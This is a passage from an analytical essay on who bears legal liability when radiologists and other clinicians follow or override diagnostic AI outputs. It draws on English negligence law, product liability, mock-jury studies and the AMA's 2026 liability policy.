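| | The clinician follows the output | The clinician overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Usually no injury from the decision, so no claim | The patient may miss a diagnosis or treatment. Did she have a good reason to disagree? |
| **The output is wrong** | The patient may come to harm. Would a competent doctor have relied on it? | Usually no injury from the decision, so no claim |

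Suppose a tool marks nothing on a chest X-ray, the radiologist agrees, and the patient turns out to have lung cancer. If the tool was suitable for that X-ray and the nodule was too faint for most radiologists to see, she probably met the standard of care. Her defence would be much weaker if the patient was lying down and the tool's instructions excluded such X-rays, or if he had been coughing up blood and she investigated no further because the result was clear.

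In a similar example from Berz, a tool for detecting brain tumours misses one and the doctor investigates no further. If a recognised body had recommended the tool, relying on it would be reasonable at first sight. But the doctor would still have to consider the tool's stated limits, the patient's history and any conflicting test results. The more serious the possible illness, the harder it would be to justify relying on an output that nobody could explain.

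A clinician can't escape liability just because nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. English courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and diagnostic tools are known to miss disease. However, the law doesn't require people to eliminate every foreseeable risk. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket club wasn't liable when a ball hit a woman outside the ground, because the chance of such an injury was very small. Berz suggests that a court might likewise accept the remaining risk from a useful AI system if the hospital had taken reasonable precautions.

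Suppose the tool marks a real cancer and the radiologist dismisses the mark. Her liability depends on how she reached that decision. If she found the same spot on a scan from five years ago and saw that it hadn't grown, she may have acted reasonably even though she was wrong. If she never looked at the marked area, she almost certainly breached her duty, though the patient suffers the same delay in both cases.

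### When a doctor may, or must, use a tool

Some lawyers expect courts to require doctors to use AI once it diagnoses better than they do. Berz disagrees, arguing that a tool that outperforms the average doctor would not necessarily have done better than a particular doctor with a particular patient. If a tool is right in 90% of cases, the average doctor in 85% and one specialist in 94%, that specialist would become less accurate by always deferring to the tool.

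This argument helps only doctors who are better than average. A doctor who is right in 75% of cases has more to gain from the tool than the published comparison suggests, and English law would judge her by the standard of a competent doctor anyway. Berz's concern about minorities is harder to answer, because a tool can improve the average result while doing worse for patients who have rare conditions or are under-represented in the training data. A general duty to follow the tool would harm those patients to benefit everyone else.

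She proposes that stronger duties should require more evidence and more information:

| The clinician | Conditions | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| May use the tool | Regulators have approved it, it suits the patient and the task, and the patient has consented if AI plays a meaningful part in the decision | Any known weakness in patients like this one |
| Must use it or explain why not | A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, has also endorsed it | Before use: its intended scope, the source of its training data and the limits of its performance |
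| Must follow its output or explain why not | She can also interpret the output in clinical terms | With each output: what most influenced it, how uncertain it is and whether the patient resembles those in the training data |

The last two rows describe what Berz thinks the law should require. She says doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. Under her proposal, a doctor could justify not using an endorsed tool if it was unavailable, the patient had refused it, or the patient's condition fell outside its scope. Evidence that the tool's training data were biased might also be enough, but a general dislike of the tool would not.

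Consent could also become an issue. If doctors know that a tool performs worse in a patient's group, Berz thinks they may have to tell the patient before relying on it. She sees a weaker case for disclosure if nobody has tested the tool in that group. That gives hospitals an awkward incentive not to look for such weaknesses, because finding one could oblige them to disclose it.

Endorsement is a sensible condition because a single doctor can't evaluate a tool's training data. The requirement for an interpretable output is less convincing. Berz suggests heat maps and lists of influential inputs, but these often look much the same whether the tool is right or wrong. Information about whether the patient resembles those in the training data would probably help the doctor more.

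Berz's framework doesn't cover generative AI, but by the same reasoning a doctor would have no duty to consult a general-purpose LLM that no recognised body had endorsed. If she followed the LLM's advice and harmed a patient, she couldn't cite an endorsement in her defence and would have to justify the advice on its medical merits.

### What the records can prove

A patient who sues over an AI output may not be able to find out what the tool produced or what the doctor did with it. Berz looks at how courts have treated missing evidence. In *Keefe* (2010), an employer had not taken legally required noise measurements, so the court viewed the employee's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), the patient asked the court to draw a conclusion from a missing call log, but the court declined because nobody had a duty to keep one.

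Berz infers that if a hospital had a duty to record an AI output and failed to do so, a judge might be more willing to believe the patient's account, though the patient would still bear the burden of proof. She also thinks that clinicians should record how they weighed the output against the other evidence. A wrong output wouldn't on its own imply negligence, because even a well-tested tool makes some errors.

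The EU's requirement to keep logs for at least six months may not help much here. In England, for example, an adult normally has three years to start a claim, from the injury or from when they learned of it. A patient with a missed cancer might not discover the mistake until long after the hospital had lawfully deleted the log. A hospital that wants to explain its decisions should keep the tool's output with the patient's record for as long as it keeps the scan.

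### The maker and the hospital

A patient may also be able to sue the company that made the tool. Product liability usually concerns whether the product was defective, so the patient may not have to prove that the company was careless. But a wrong output doesn't necessarily make the product defective. If a company accurately advertises that its nodule detector misses 5% of nodules, a patient whose nodule is among that 5% will struggle to show a defect. The patient would have a better case if an update had raised the miss rate to 30% and the company hadn't warned anyone.

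US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A company can often meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who is then responsible for using the warning properly. FDA clearance through the 510(k) pathway, which most AI devices have used, generally doesn't prevent patients from suing under state law, but the stricter premarket approval blocks many such claims.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The technology company Cognizant notes in *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) that companies that build AI into medical devices count as manufacturers under the directive. The patient still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can presume a defect if, for example, the company fails to disclose relevant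 evidence.

Hospitals can be liable in two ways. An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, which means that it has to pay even if it did nothing wrong itself. Berz points out that this doctrine doesn't fit AI, because software isn't an employee. If the software errs and no member of staff was negligent, the hospital has nobody's negligence to answer for. (One scholar she cites, Phillip Morgan, has proposed a statute to extend vicarious liability to AI.)

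A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by buying a tool without checking that it suits its patients, or by ignoring signs that the tool has become less accurate. Proving causation could be the main difficulty in such a claim. Suppose an update reduces a tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, and the hospital carelessly fails to notice. The tool now misses 20 of every 100 cancers, but the old version would have missed ten of them anyway. If a patient knows only that his cancer was among the 20, there is a 50% chance that the old version would have caught it, which is just short of "more probable than not". If sensitivity had fallen to 75%, the chance would be 60%.

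Berz describes a similar dispute in *XYZ v Schering* (2002), about whether contraceptive pills had caused heart and circulatory disease. The court considered a test of whether the pills had doubled the risk. Berz notes that judges are reluctant to decide individual cases from population figures. There may be better evidence in software cases, because if the company has kept the old version, an expert could run the patient's scan through it and see whether it marks the cancer.

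### What mock jurors decided

With no real verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In one such experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues gave 652 people a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and 682 people a case in which a radiologist missed a cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of each case. One version involved no AI. In the others, the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

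| The AI's role in the brain bleed case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | about 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed that the radiologist missed | 72.9% |

In the cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 130 people. With groups that size, the 17-point gap between the no-AI version and the one in which the AI found the bleed is unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point gap between no AI and an AI that also missed the bleed easily could be. So a correct AI made the radiologist's position worse, but there is little evidence that a mistaken one protected her unless jurors knew its error rate.

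It is unclear why the error rate helped. Jurors may have thought it reasonable to rely on a negative result that was rarely wrong, or they may have realised that any reader misses some bleeds. Bernstein favours the second kind of explanation. He thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who disagrees with it once they learn that it isn't.

In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the same group tested the effect of a radiologist's workflow. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old man who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged his brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for someone with a brain bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read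 the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI's result and then again with it.

The study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) found a breach of duty after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. The difference is 22 points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33). The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved. Both experiments used the same basic case, so reading twice may remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with a correct AI, though the participants were different.

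The two versions differed in both the number of readings and their order, so we can't tell which mattered. Jurors may have credited the radiologist for spending more time on the scan, or for forming her own opinion before seeing the AI's. A third version, in which she read the scan twice but saw the AI's result before both readings, would have helped separate these explanations. She missed the bleed both times, so the second reading didn't help this patient. The experiment therefore shows how a department might reduce its legal risk, but it did not test whether double reading catches more bleeds.

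The mock jurors also read only a short summary, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses argue over what a competent radiologist would have seen, receives instructions from a judge and discusses the case before reaching a verdict. Participants judged whether the radiologist had met her duty of care, but not whether an earlier diagnosis would have prevented the brain damage, which could decide a real claim. They also knew the case had ended badly, which may have made the bleed seem easier to see. In England, a judge would decide the claim without a jury.

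These limits make the percentages a poor forecast of how often radiologists would lose in court. The differences between versions are more informative, because participants in every group had the same limited information. These differences could also affect cases that never reach a jury, since lawyers negotiate settlements partly by estimating what a jury would do.

### Does this punish independent judgement?

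Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks these attitudes discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. If you disagree and are wrong, he told Penn State, "this will be used against you." When radiologists go along with the AI for this reason, patients have further scans and tests, which raise healthcare costs for everyone. Doctors call this defensive medicine, meaning care given mainly to protect the doctor from a lawsuit.

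The argument is stronger than the jury percentages suggest, because courts see only some of a doctor's decisions. In the earlier screening example, a tool flags 116 of 1,000 people, of whom 18 have the disease and 98 don't. Suppose a careful radiologist correctly dismisses 80 of the false alarms but also dismisses one real case. Only the patient whose disease she missed has much reason to sue. The 80 healthy people would not sue her for sparing them an unnecessary biopsy, and few would have sued if she had ordered an extra scan.

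The doctor can therefore protect herself by ordering tests for all 116. Whether this benefits patients depends on the test. Another quick scan for 80 healthy people might be worth it to find one more cancer, but 80 lung biopsies probably would not be. Her legal incentive is the same in both cases. AI adds to this existing problem by leaving a written record of its warning. Going by the brain bleed figures, a warning raises her chance of losing a case over a missed diagnosis from 56% to 73%.

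The mock jurors weren't necessarily being unfair, since a doctor who ignores a correct warning may be more at fault than one who never received one. Neither experiment can show whether people are especially harsh on doctors who disagree with AI, because neither included a version in which a human colleague flagged the scan. If 73% sided with the patient in that version too, jurors would be punishing doctors for ignoring a warning, whatever its source.

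The radiologist in these mock trials was also always wrong. The title of Das's *Radiologists who disagree with AI seem to lose in mock jury trials* omits this, which could give the impression that jurors object to any disagreement with AI. The experiments did not include a doctor who followed a false alarm and injured a patient with unnecessary treatment. Jurors might well blame that doctor too, which would give doctors a reason not to defer to AI automatically.

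None of the evidence reviewed here directly shows that fear of lawsuits changes what radiologists do. Doctors in the trials of diagnostic advice often rejected correct suggestions, but they were working on written cases and nobody could sue them. A hospital could test for the effect by changing how it records radiologists' disagreements with the AI, then comparing how often they order further tests after a flag before and since the change.

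Two measures can reduce doctors' incentive to defer to the tool without changing the law. A defendant could tell the jury how often the tool's flags are wrong, which is 84% of the time in the screening example. A radiologist who records her own reading first, then her reason for dismissing a flag, has better evidence that she took care. Both measures favour doctors who check properly, but they take time, and a reliable error rate for the hospital's own patients may not exist.

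### Can the clinician be the safeguard?

Regulators and professional bodies mostly expect the clinician to catch the AI's mistakes. The usual legal argument is that a doctor can't delegate her duty of care to a machine. Berz holds that the clinician must be able to justify the decision in terms other people can understand, however sophisticated the system is. Similarly, in *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* (2026), the AMA describes AI as an assistive tool and physician oversight as essential whenever AI is used in patient care.

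Patients benefit when one identifiable person has examined them and is answerable for the decision. If doctors could blame the software, they would have less reason to look at the scan. This arrangement also has some public support. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) refers to polling in which more adults were open to health uses of AI if a human did a final review.

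Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026) that relying on clinicians to catch AI errors shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst on ultrasound, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. They say clinicians shouldn't be the final safeguard for patients, because busy clinicians can't reliably detect errors in complex systems whose workings they can't see.

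Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argue in *Calibrating AI Reliance* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) that organisations and the public expect doctors to have an almost superhuman ability to know when to trust an AI system and when to overrule it. They think this burden may itself contribute to burnout and errors.

The legal and practical arguments conflict less than they seem to. Doctors have a duty to take reasonable care, so a doctor who misses a mistake that no competent doctor could have detected is, in principle, not negligent. The critics' complaint is stronger as a prediction about how real disputes will go. In the brain bleed case, half the participants still blamed the radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed too. Even a doctor with a good defence may spend years fighting a claim.

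The critics have a stronger case about safety. Holding a doctor responsible for an error doesn't enable her to see it, and there is strong evidence that clinicians miss many errors. A hospital shouldn't count her signature as a safety measure unless it has tested how many errors she catches. But she is better placed than anyone else to catch some mistakes, such as a summary that lists a drug the patient has stopped taking, because she can ask him. She can't tell from one thyroid scan that the tool performs badly on images from her clinic's ultrasound machine, whereas the maker or the hospital could have measured that.

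Hospitals could also avoid leaving every disagreement to one doctor. Berz suggests that a second physician automatically review disagreements when the stakes are high, particularly if the AI's confidence is low, and that standing panels of doctors, data scientists, lawyers and ethicists handle disputes that remain. A panel would be far too slow for a suspected brain bleed, but it could decide how staff should handle recurring types of disagreement. KFF reports that California enacted a law in 2026 requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI.

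If the law does excuse the doctor, the patient may have nobody to claim from. Suppose a well-tested tool misses a faint nodule, as its maker warned it sometimes would, and a careful radiologist misses it too. The tool isn't defective, and neither the radiologist nor the hospital was negligent. This can already happen without AI, but it may become more common as more people and companies share in each diagnosis. Berz mentions two possible remedies: dividing liability in proportion to each party's contribution, and paying patients from a fund without proof of fault. New Zealand already compensates many treatment injuries without requiring patients to prove fault. Such a fund would remove much of the pressure to blame the doctor, but hospitals and makers would still need a reason to prevent errors.

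### The AMA's liability policy

On 9 November 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy of campaigning for laws that would prevent patients from holding a physician liable for not using an AI tool or for rejecting its advice. NewsBreak reports that the policy would also make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable, rather than the physician, when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. The policy does not itself change the law, and *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA wants both federal and state legislation.

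Protecting doctors who decline AI advice addresses the problem found in the mock jury experiments. A radiologist who had carefully examined a flagged spot and thought it harmless would no longer need to order a biopsy to protect herself. The protection would also keep a hospital from creating an unstated duty to follow a tool's advice simply by buying the tool.

Taken literally, though, the protection would cover careless decisions as well as careful ones. A radiologist who dismissed a correct flag without opening the image would be as protected as one who had compared the image with three earlier scans. A patient harmed by that carelessness could not bring a claim, even though he could have if a human colleague had given the same warning. Such broad protection could also discourage doctors from using good tools, because they would be immune if they ignored the advice but could still face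 a claim if they followed it and it was wrong.

A narrower law could avoid most of these problems. It might provide that disagreeing with an AI output isn't by itself evidence of negligence, while still letting the patient show that the doctor examined him or his scan carelessly. The AI's flag would still be relevant to what the doctor knew at the time. This is close to how Berz thinks ordinary negligence law should work, so the law would mainly give certainty to doctors who can't wait for courts to decide enough cases.

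Making vendors liable for defects is easier to defend, because a doctor can neither find nor fix a fault in the software. But most wrong outputs are the misses and false alarms that any imperfect tool produces, not defects in the legal sense, and a doctor who followed one would seem to gain nothing from either part of the policy. The rule could also excuse too much if it protected the doctor whenever the product was defective. If a faulty update causes a tool to miss a large tumour and the radiologist never looks at the scan, both the company and the radiologist have contributed to the harm, and existing law can hold both liable.

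The policy may also be hard to reconcile with the AMA's insistence on physician oversight. The AMA could reply that a doctor should answer for her own judgement but not for a company's faulty product. That is a good argument for protecting her from liability for defects, but it doesn't justify immunity for declining advice, because declining is entirely her own judgement.

The AMA's earlier positions were more balanced. A previous policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, sought to assign liability to whoever was best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm. It also held that anyone who required doctors to use an AI system should bear the resulting liability, and that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses. In October 2026, two weeks after its framework for agentic AI, the AMA released a liability framework that divides responsibility among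 physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Under that framework, the radiologist who never looked at the scan would bear some responsibility.

Bruce adds that the October framework targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, under which a hospital or practice agrees to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. Such a clause could undo much of what the AMA wants, because a vendor ordered to pay a patient might recover the money from the clinic that bought the tool. A small practice may have little power to refuse the clause, so a law that made vendors liable would also have to limit how far they can pass the cost to buyers.
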